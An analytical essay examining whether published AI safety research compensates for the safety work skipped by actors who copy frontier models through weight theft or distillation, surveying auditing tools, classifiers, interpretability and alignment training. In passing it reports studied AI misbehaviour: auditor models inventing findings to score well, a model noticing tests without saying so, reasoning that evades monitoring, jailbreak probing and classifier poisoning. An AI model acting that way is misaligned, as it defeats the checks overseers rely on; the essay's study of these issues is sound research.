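# Whether published AI safety research makes up for the missing safety work of those who copy frontier AI

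## The question, its terms and the argument in four premises

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It may, for example, write software, answer biology questions and operate a computer. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually reach each new level of capability first, and they spend part of their effort on making their models safer. Others can then copy the capability without copying the safety work. Some people think this matters little, because companies and universities publish so much safety research that a copier can make up for what it skipped. Whether they are right depends on how much of that research a copier would use.

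One form of safety work is alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers do much of this through further training, after the model has learned from a large body of text. They reward the answers they want, such as help with a chemistry exercise, and discourage the ones they don't, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. Another form is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which may reveal things that its answers don't. Developers also run provider-side safeguards, which are filters and monitors on their own servers that check what users ask and what the model returns.

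A developer's safety framework ties this work to decisions by setting out in writing which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. The report also records that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Somebody had to design those tests, treat an inconclusive result as a reason for caution, and pay for the safeguards, and the models' files contain none of that work.

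### How capability is copied, and what stays behind

The originator is the developer that first builds a frontier capability. A copier is an actor that gains the capability from the originator's weights, secrets or outputs without the originator's consent. How much of the originator's safety work the copier lacks depends on what it took.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. A thief who takes the file also gets the alignment training, because the same weights make the model both capable and likely to refuse, though the refusals last only until the thief trains them away. The thief does not get the provider-side safeguards, which stay on the originator's servers, or the staff who knew what the tests had found.

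A departing employee or an intruder may instead take methods, such as the model's design, the training recipe or the way of preparing data. The copier then trains its own model, and none of the original model's learned restraint carries over. A leaked recipe may include the alignment steps, but the copier has to pay to run them and can leave them out.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation becomes copying when the owner of the stronger model has not consented. What the new model learns depends on what the copier asks the stronger one. A model trained on answers about code gets better at coding. It learns when to refuse only if the answers include refusals, and a copier who wants capability has reason to remove those.

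### The worry as Anthropic stated it

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that models built through such attacks are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. On 23 February the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected over 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The prompts targeted coding, the use of software tools and the reasoning a model needs to carry out long tasks on its own. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

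Anthropic supports its charge of copying with IP addresses, request metadata and, in Moonshot's case, a match with the public profiles of senior staff. Its claim about safeguards is an inference from how distillation works, and Anthropic offers no test of any model from the three firms. The inference is reasonable, because the sample prompt Anthropic printed is a request for a data analyst's reasoning, and thousands of answers to such prompts would contain few refusals for a model to learn from. But Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and in the same statement it argues for export controls on advanced chips.

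Anthropic says, however, that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek was doing alignment work on a copied capability, in the strict sense of making a model behave as its developer intends, and it was working on a restraint that it had a reason to want.

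OpenAI made much the same point that month in a memo to a committee of Congress, writing that safeguards often fall away when someone copies capability through distillation (Taipei Times, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went further in April. He wrote in a memo that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they build (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). A copier that merely neglected safety might take up published methods if they were cheap and easy to use, but publishing will not help with one that deliberately removed safeguards it already had.

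TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* found no public response from any of the three accused firms, and Babu, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, got no immediate reply for Reuters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described a sceptical reception, since Anthropic had itself settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion over books that authors said it had taken from pirate libraries. This criticism bears on Anthropic's standing to object, but not on whether a distilled model is safe.

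Fuller replies to later accusations came in the summer. After Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of distillation in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the charge an attempt to hold China back. In a statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese ministry's spokesperson said that the American accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many US companies distil Chinese models, but did not address safeguards.

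### The safety deficit and the offset

The safety deficit is the gap between the safety work the originator does and the safety work the copier does at the same capability. The baseline is the originator's actual practice rather than an ideal developer's. If the originator never ran a certain test, a copier that skips it adds nothing to the deficit, however dangerous the omission. This definition limits the question to the harm that copying adds. But the deficit also shrinks when the originator does less safety work, so a small deficit does not show that either developer is safe.

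The words "at the same capability" matter too. According to the Kratsios memo, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* (2026), distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, though they perform comparably on selected benchmarks. A copier whose model is weaker than its scores suggest may need fewer precautions, and a comparison at equal scores would then overstate how much safety work is missing.

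The offset is the part of the deficit that disappears because safety work was published. Write S_orig for the originator's safety level, S_pub for the copier's level with published work available, and S_0 for the level the same copier would have reached without it. Then

offset = (S_pub − S_0) / (S_orig − S_0)

An offset of 0 means that publication changed nothing for this copier, and an offset of 1 means that it brought the copier up to the originator's level. The formula applies only when S_orig is higher than S_0, because a copier that would have matched the originator unaided has no deficit to offset.

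Nobody can observe S_0, because safety research has been public for years and no copier has had to do without it. Even a perfect audit of a copier would measure only S_pub. This is a serious difficulty because good behaviour has sources other than published research. If investigators found a copied model that refused to help with weapons, the refusals might have come with stolen weights, been required by a national law, or resulted from a similar method that the copier's engineers developed independently. In all these cases the refusals belong in S_0, and the offset could be nil even though the model looks well behaved. Researchers therefore have to estimate the offset indirectly, for example by tracing a particular safeguard to a particular paper.

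Originators also read one another's papers, so S_orig would be lower in a world without publication, but the formula keeps it at its real value. No one has a scale that measures a developer's safety as a single number, either. The formula is useful mainly for keeping the argument clear.

### The optimistic argument

The case for thinking that published research makes up for most of the deficit needs four premises:

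1. The safety work that matters is published.
2. The copier is able to apply it.
3. The copier chooses to apply it.
4. The copier does so in time.

Each can fail. A paper may describe a method but leave out the data, the thresholds and the failed attempts that taught the staff how to use it. A copier's ability to use published work depends on what innovation researchers call absorptive capacity, which is how well an organisation can recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. Organisations build it largely by doing related research themselves, and a copier has skipped some of that research. A copier may also choose not to apply safety work, because doing so costs money and causes delay, and an actor that wanted the capability for an attack has no use for a model that refuses. Finally, a safeguard may arrive after the harm, which it cannot undo.

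The premises can also hold by degrees, which allows some arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that published work accounts for 0.7 of what separates the originator from the copier. The copier can apply 0.8 of that, chooses to apply 0.5 of what it can, and gets 0.6 of what it chose done in time. The offset is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168

or about 0.17. On a scale where the originator stands at 100 and the copier without published work at 20, publication lifts the copier to about 33. Every share in the example was a half or better, and yet five-sixths of the deficit remains. For four equal shares to give an offset of one half, each would have to be about 0.84.

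Multiplying the figures works only if each is a share of what the previous step left. The 0.5, for example, is the share the copier chooses from the work it can apply, not from everything the originator did. The multiplication also assumes that half the safety work brings half the benefit, but the benefits of real safety work are less evenly spread. A test for dangerous capabilities does almost no good if nobody will act on the result, and the offset would then be smaller than the product. But a single good filter might stop most misuse, and the offset would then be larger than the product even if the copier adopted little else.

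Multiplying averages taken over many copiers can also give the wrong offset. Suppose each of the four premises holds completely for half of all copiers and fails for the other half. Multiplying the averages gives 0.06. But if the same half meets every premise, because the copiers with skilled staff are also the willing and the quick ones, the average offset is 0.5.

An optimist could also object that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and assigning a modest fraction to each. The objection is fair, and the invented figures are not evidence about the real offset. They do illustrate why the optimist needs a high share at every step. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so one low share is enough to make the offset small.

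### Why fast followers are only a proxy

Direct evidence about copiers is scarce, because thieves do not publish safety reports and firms accused of copying deny it or keep quiet. There is more evidence about fast followers, developers that reach similar capability soon after the originator through any mix of their own work and borrowing. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* gives the example of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download and run its trained parameters) praised for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working through tasks on its own. David Sacks, who formerly led the White House's work on AI, estimated that the US was six to nine months ahead of China. Several Chinese developers signed safety commitments in 2024, and outsiders can test the models they release. However, a developer's closeness to the frontier does not show how much of its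 progress came from borrowing.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is one example. Kratsios said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's model Fable and had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Randy Xia, of Moonshot's team, replied that only 15 days separated the two releases and joked about a Guinness record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, gave the Chinese press a longer denial, crediting K3's gains to original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked the release on other grounds but granted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to a lack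 of evidence.

The American government then repeated the charge in more detail. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms, called distillation the core of their development strategy, and wrote that Moonshot had trained K3 on significant amounts of Fable data. Both sides may be partly right. Fifteen days are too few to build a frontier model from another model's answers, but perhaps enough to use those answers in the last stage of training, and the agencies also list older Claude models among Moonshot's sources. The advisory has weaknesses too. Its list of sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1. And as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out, the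 disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes across China's AI sector. Neither a developer's nationality nor its closeness to the frontier is a reason to call it a copier.

The behavior of fast followers is evidence about other copiers too. A fast follower has usually trained large models itself, employs researchers who read the literature, and has customers and a government to answer to. A group that stole a file of weights may have none of these. If fast followers fail to take up published safety work, most copiers probably fail too, but a fast follower that does take it up is only weak evidence that a thief would. There are exceptions, such as a state agency with stolen weights, plenty of money and a strong wish to keep the model under control. Its copy would also start with the refusals that the originator trained into the model.

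## What safety work is published and what is kept back

The optimist's first premise is that developers publish the safety work that matters, and they do publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, lists 127 publications by those companies from 2023 to May 2026 that might help avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. Anthropic produced 46, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28, together about nine-tenths of the total. Meta produced nine and Alibaba four. The index lists none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

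Other counts differ because they use different methods. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page showed 50 posts from its alignment team, 35 from its interpretability team and 39 from the team that stress-tests its models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted only 64 papers from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic between 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for shared authorship. Those figures cover all kinds of generative AI research. The paper also found that companies' work on safety and reliability dominates the field by citations, although universities publish more papers overall.

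None of these counts can test the premise, because outsiders don't know how much safety work the same companies did but didn't publish. Asking what readers get from the published work is more useful.

### Methods and tools

Some alignment methods are simple enough to describe in a sentence. "Model Spec Midtraining", a May 2026 paper on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes adding a step before the usual alignment training, in which a model is trained to understand the document that sets out how it should behave. This step improves how the model applies the later training to new situations. Anthropic also publishes the document for its own models, so a copier can get both the idea and the text for free.

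A copier that follows Anthropic's published method does not get the examples used to train Claude. Ai2, an American research institute, does release such data for its own models. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used the data to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Claude. The copier has to write its own examples, and has no working set to compare them with if its model misbehaves.

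Auditing software is published more completely. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to audit another. The auditor invents a situation and holds a long conversation with the model under test, looking for bad behaviour, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to stop models from detecting the test, and its code is free to download. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and announced an add-on that runs the tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. According to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026), Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A copier can therefore download a tool that Anthropic relies on to test its own models.

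The user has to supply the auditor and the judge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both, and its appendix describes their roles in detail. To test for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), the auditor makes one clearly harmful request under a pretext it invents, such as a role-play. The judge gives 1 for a clear refusal, 5 to 7 for meaningful partial help and 8 to 10 for concrete help. Anyone could reuse that scale, but they would still have to decide what score should stop a release.

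Petri's results also depend on how people use it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether an auditor does better with extra material about its target. Auditors given a codebase sometimes elicited less of the behaviour they were looking for, and transcripts of the target's past behaviour did not convincingly help. A copier could therefore run Petri correctly, get a low score and wrongly conclude that its model rarely shows the behaviour.

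In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, to investigate models with hidden behaviours. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Two earlier attempts had failed because the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to assert conclusions it had not established. The successful method had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and included some targets with no hidden behaviours. Readers get the paper, the code and an account of what went wrong, which papers often omit, but not the trained auditor, because it is a version of a model whose weights Anthropic does not release.

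Interpretability research is divided in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state, into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned it.

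Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the training code, along with finished versions of the tool for popular open-weight models. Each finished version is made to read a particular model, so a thief with Claude's weights would have to train a new one. A copier that had built on one of those open models might be able to start from the released version. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also released code and ready-made files for an improved way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers, with a demonstration on an open Qwen model. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

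Many provider-side safeguards rely on safety classifiers, which are models that flag text that breaks a rule. In October 2025 OpenAI released the weights of one, gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against rules its user writes. Much less is public about the classifiers that guard the leading products. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks that get past its biological-weapons classifiers, and had compared it with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the same work. The goal was for the system to match everything that hundreds of bounty hunters had found, and Anthropic counts this goal as met. A copier learns from this that the approach can work, but doesn't get the classifiers, the automated system or a list of the attacks that succeeded.

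### Frameworks and risk reports

Safety frameworks are published in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised theirs in April 2026, and a developer that copies frontier AI could adopt any of them almost word for word. But the Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. If a framework requires a risk to be "acceptable", the people who apply it have to decide what that means.

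The commitments have also become weaker. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment if its safeguards were not ready. In the second, it said it might, and the current version contains no such commitment. Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and made any delay depend partly on whether the company has a significant lead. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

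Under that last provision, a reckless copier could give an originator grounds to relax its own precautions. The safety deficit would then shrink for a reason unrelated to publication.

Developers issue a system card with a new model to report what their tests found. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is a warning to anyone who plans to supervise such a model by reading what it writes. The card's results would apply to a copy made from stolen weights until the thief changed it, because it would be the same model that Anthropic tested. A distilled model is a different model, so its developer would have to run the tests again.

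Outsiders cannot check the tests behind a card. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that even when the inspector's tools are open source, no outsider can confirm that the developer tested the system customers use, or that the transcript is complete. This is mainly a problem for the public, but a copier also can't tell a thorough negative result from a careless one.

Anthropic also writes risk reports, and it says in its policy that it expects some public versions to have important gaps. An outside reviewer must examine a report on Anthropic's most capable models if the redactions remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important". The reviewer and many employees see nearly everything, but a copier gets only the redacted version.

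### What stays inside, and why

Developers have described some of their internal monitoring. OpenAI has said that a strong reasoning model reviews the work of the coding agents its staff use, including the agents' written reasoning and every tool they call, and alerts people to suspicious actions. A competent engineer could copy the design from this description, but it omits the incidents from which OpenAI learned which alerts to take seriously.

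OpenAI's published accounts of its internal safety tests seem to be incomplete, since outside assessors need to work on its premises to judge the tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes assessments of its alignment, safeguards and monitoring by four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on site, under rules about what they may publish and when. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).

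Security is a good reason for some of this secrecy. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs correct answers, which are themselves dangerous. Publishing the test would also ruin it, because later models would be trained on the questions. Revealing exactly how a deployed classifier works would help people evade it. But developers do not withhold everything that could help an attacker. In April and May 2026, Anthropic published one study of how an attacker might plant a hidden weakness in a classifier by tampering with its training data, and another of the blind spots in leading monitoring systems.

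Commercial value is probably the stronger reason for keeping training data back. The examples that teach a model when to refuse also teach it the judgement and manner that customers pay for, so a company cannot easily publish one without the other.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action can also deter American developers from working together on safety, even when the law would allow it. Competition law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict output, fix prices or divide up a market, and sharing sensitive information can also create legal risk. A joint promise to pause training looks rather like an agreement to restrict output. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what was allowed. Felstead proposes new legislation and guidance to protect joint testing, the exchange of alignment methods and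 reports of near-misses.

But this argument applies only to companies dealing privately with each other. A developer that publishes a paper or a dataset has made no agreement with a competitor, so competition law explains little of what is missing from the public record. Legal reform could even widen the deficit. Six large American companies already share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and few details of the arrangement are public. If the law let them share more, the originators would become safer and a copier outside the group would gain nothing. Reform would still be worthwhile, because the originators' added safety would outweigh the wider deficit, but it would not support the optimist's case.

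The published material is strongest on how to study a model's behaviour and weakest on how to stop people from misusing it. Audit software and interpretability code are free, but developers keep their biological test questions and working classifiers private. This weakens the case that published research makes up for copiers' missing safety work, because Anthropic's complaint about distillation was chiefly about bioweapons and cyberattacks. The first premise holds fairly well for the risk that a copied model departs from its instructions, but much less well for the risk that a customer, such as a terrorist, misuses it.

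### Publishing an unfinished science

Even if a developer published all its safety work, a copier that adopted it would still inherit problems that nobody has solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists as an open question whether training against misaligned preferences will fail. Apollo also holds that we cannot predict what the next generation of models will do from tests of today's models.

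Anthropic's interpretability team tried for years to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains the change in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

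Part of Lindsey's reason is that developers usually supervise a model by reading what it writes, including its reasoning, and this may be becoming less effective. It catches less as more of the model's work happens internally. Mythos 5.2 is one example, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The alternative is to inspect the model's activations directly. Lindsey says this can catch problems that reading the output would miss, but is not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

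The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Rosu and Wang cite a 2026 benchmark on which the automated auditing systems that developers use in practice largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

An optimist could fairly reply that the originator has the same unreliable tools, so a problem neither developer can solve does not add to the copier's safety deficit. The science is unfinished, which is a reason to worry about frontier AI in general, but this does not affect the first premise.

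The reply is right about problems that nobody can solve, but it goes too far if it treats an unreliable tool as equally useful to everyone. Anthropic can use a method that is too weak to be its main defence because it has other defences, including classifiers, logs and staff who investigate when something looks wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their tool's findings about Claude against independent methods. A copier that downloads the tool and has little else would be using its makers' supplementary check as its main defence. The same method can therefore help the originator a good deal and the copier very little, and that difference should count as part of the deficit.

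Even where published research makes up for the safety work a copier hasn't done, it doesn't remove the risk added by having another developer. If two developers run a model that nobody can reliably monitor, an accident is more likely than if only one does, however careful the second is.

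## What it takes to apply published safety methods to a copied system

A developer that downloads a safety paper still has to make the method work on its own model, and the optimist's second premise is that a copier can do this. How hard it is depends on the method, the copier's staff and what the copier took from the originator.

### Absorptive capacity

A firm's ability to absorb outside knowledge depends mostly on what its staff already know, as Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). People learn new things by connecting them to old ones, so staff who know nothing about a field may not recognise a useful finding in it. The paper cites an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

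A firm that has not built this capacity through its own research cannot easily buy it. New recruits and consultants may know the field, but they don't know the firm's systems and routines. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to fit in. Hiring one expert to read the literature is not enough either, because the colleagues who use the findings need some background too.

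A firm that neglects a fast-moving field may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Its staff know too little to notice that the field has become important, so they see no reason to invest, and every year of delay makes it more expensive to start. A copier that has never studied how models behave under test could be locked out of safety work in the same way.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more when useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. Basic science is usually harder to absorb than applied science because nobody produced it with the firm's problems in mind. Spending rose with the importance of basic science to an industry, but not with the importance of applied science. This supports the theory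 only indirectly, since the data cover research spending and not how much firms learned.

The theory suggests that a copier should do well with finished software and badly with the judgement that an originator's staff acquired through experience. If anyone can use a piece of knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own research makes no difference. Knowledge is harder to absorb when it is complex, unwritten, fast-changing or remote from the firm's needs. The route of copying also matters, because a distiller has to train a model, which takes many of the same skills as alignment training, whereas someone who steals the weights only has to run the model.

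### Training a model to follow written principles

Somebody has to write the principles the model should follow, collect prompts that test them, and generate several answers to each prompt. People or another model then score the answers, and training rewards the model for answers that score well. Finally, testers try prompts the model has not seen and check that it hasn't learned to refuse everything.

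Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this at Peking University with people as judges. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because a single ranking is confusing when the more helpful answer is also the more dangerous one. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, R, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, C, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The language model then learned to

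maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where E is the average over many prompts and answers, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. During training the system puts more weight on harm when the average cost is over the limit, and less when it is under.

Limiting only the average cost is a weakness. If d is 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.4, so the model meets the limit although one answer in ten is seriously harmful. Dai and colleagues settled for an average because they had no practical way to enforce a limit on every possible answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on their method, notes that the original method offers no formal guarantee that the finished model will stay within its limit.

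Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model built on Meta's LLaMA, through three rounds of training. Their first prompts came mainly from public safety datasets, including some referenced in a 2022 paper by Anthropic. From the second round on, they also attacked the model themselves to find prompts the datasets had missed. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023), which used a related Peking University dataset, also reports less harmful answers to hostile prompts, but it measured harm with a cost model like the one used in training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), using a later dataset, found that separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gave better results on both than a single label.

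The link to Anthropic's paper lets outsiders trace some of this safety work to material another institution had made public. The Peking University team in turn released its own data and code.

Alibaba's Qwen team used models to do most of the labelling for its safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) begins with a written policy that lists nine categories, including violence, self-harm and politically sensitive topics. The team gathered 1.19 million labelled samples. It had to generate unsafe answers with models that had not yet received safety training, because its finished models rarely produced any. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and people labelled a small set by hand as a reference. The team then trained Qwen3Guard on the samples to label text safe, controversial or unsafe.

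The team then used the classifier as a judge while retraining Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on about 20,000 samples. When it rewarded safety alone, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing more than 95% of requests. A second version also rewarded helpfulness, and penalised both refusals and unsafe answers, the unsafe ones more heavily. That version gave these results, in per cent:

| | Without reasoning: before | After | With reasoning: before | After |
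|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | 64.7 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 97.4 |
| Safe answers, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 83.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Correct answers on GPQA, a science test | 41.7 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 51.2 |

The team kept Qwen3Guard out of this evaluation because the model might have learned to score well with that judge. Results from the two judges it used instead still differ by 12 to 14 points after training. A copier with only WildGuard would think the job was nearly finished, while one with only Qwen3-235B would see that about one answer in seven was still unsafe. The lower science score with reasoning switched on is also a real drawback. A competent engineer could learn all this from the report. But the experiment used a four-billion-parameter model and does not establish that Alibaba trains its largest models the same way.

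A thief with stolen weights gets the originator's alignment training and may not need to apply the published methods. But if the thief wants the model to follow different principles, or damages its restraint by training it for a new purpose, they need prompts, a judge and enough computing power to train a frontier model. A distiller has to do the alignment training from scratch. It already has the equipment and engineers, so most of the extra expense is for the prompts, judging and tests.

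A model can also learn some restraint by accident. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores how much the company discloses, quotes DeepSeek as saying that the web pages used to train its V3 model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not included them intentionally. If some of those answers were refusals, V3 may have learned from them without anyone at DeepSeek adopting a safety method, and the benefit would belong in S_0 instead of the offset. DeepSeek also says it filters hateful and violent material from its training data, but Stanford CRFM gave it no credit for explaining how, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filters draw on published research.

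### Adding provider-side safeguards

A filter is easier to adopt than a training method because it comes already trained. Qwen3Guard is free to download, and its largest version has eight billion parameters, so it takes little compute to run alongside a frontier model. *SalamahBench* (2026), a project that tests the safety of Arabic language models, used that version without having to build its own classifier.

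The provider places the filter between the user and the model, chooses how suspicious a text must be before the filter acts, and decides what happens then. Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the end may act too late. Alibaba's streaming version checks every token (a word or part of a word) and raises a flag after two suspicious tokens in a row. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. The filter did worse on a model's reasoning, which is less orderly than its answers. When the test included reasoning, the filter caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

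Choosing a safety classifier's setting takes more skill than installing the software. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the largest model an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven English tests of harmful prompts, against 87.0 for the best earlier classifier. F1 falls with both missed harm and false alarms. But for each test the team counted whichever of two settings scored higher, a strict one that treats controversial text as unsafe or a loose one that treats it as safe. A provider has to pick a setting without knowing what its users will ask. With either setting fixed, the team's own figures average about 86, slightly below the older classifier. On harmful answers, the model keeps its lead with the strict setting fixed, at 83.6 against 79.9. An inexperienced copier would probably rely on the 90.0 average.

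A filter of this kind works the same way however the model was copied, because it reads only text. *PGuard* (2026) calls such filters external and contrasts them with native ones, which read signals from inside the protected model. If an originator had released a native filter for its own model, someone who stole the weights could reuse it, but someone who distilled the model would have to adapt the filter to the new model. Such adaptation can be awkward even for specialists. *PGuard* had to calibrate two published native filters itself because no official settings were available.

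A working filter also needs staff who read its alerts, investigate repeated attempts and respond when users find a way round it. They need a way to measure whether it stops the worst misuse. Qwen3Guard's policy lists weapons under violence and has no separate category for biology, and good scores on general tests are weak evidence that it would stop someone trying to make a pathogen. Originators keep their best tests for this kind of misuse private. If the copier releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

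### Fitting an interpretability tool

A sparse autoencoder translates a model's activations into a vocabulary that people may be able to read. It learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each f measures how strongly an entry is present, and nearly all of them are zero. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as the Chinese language or an online scam. To train the tool, they run the model on a lot of text, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the dictionary until the sums closely match the activations. They then read the passages in which an entry is most active and name it. After that, they have to test whether the entry helps to detect or change the behaviour.

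A dictionary describes one layer of one model, and the numbers inside another model have different meanings. Alibaba therefore trained a separate autoencoder for every layer of seven models for *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The work can be enormous. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of tools for the open Gemma 3 models, required storing about 110 petabytes of data and has more than a trillion parameters in total.

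A university can train autoencoders on a smaller scale. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 of them for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes. Storing activations takes thousands of times more space than storing the text, so the researchers generated activations as needed and discarded them after use. With this method, a single A100, a standard data-centre processor, can train autoencoders for a model of that size. The researchers adapted a design published by OpenAI researchers that keeps only the strongest entries for each activation. Their version needed about 50 active entries where an older design needed 150, and reconstructed the activations at least as well. They checked a sample of entries by hand and could find no meaning in about a tenth of them.

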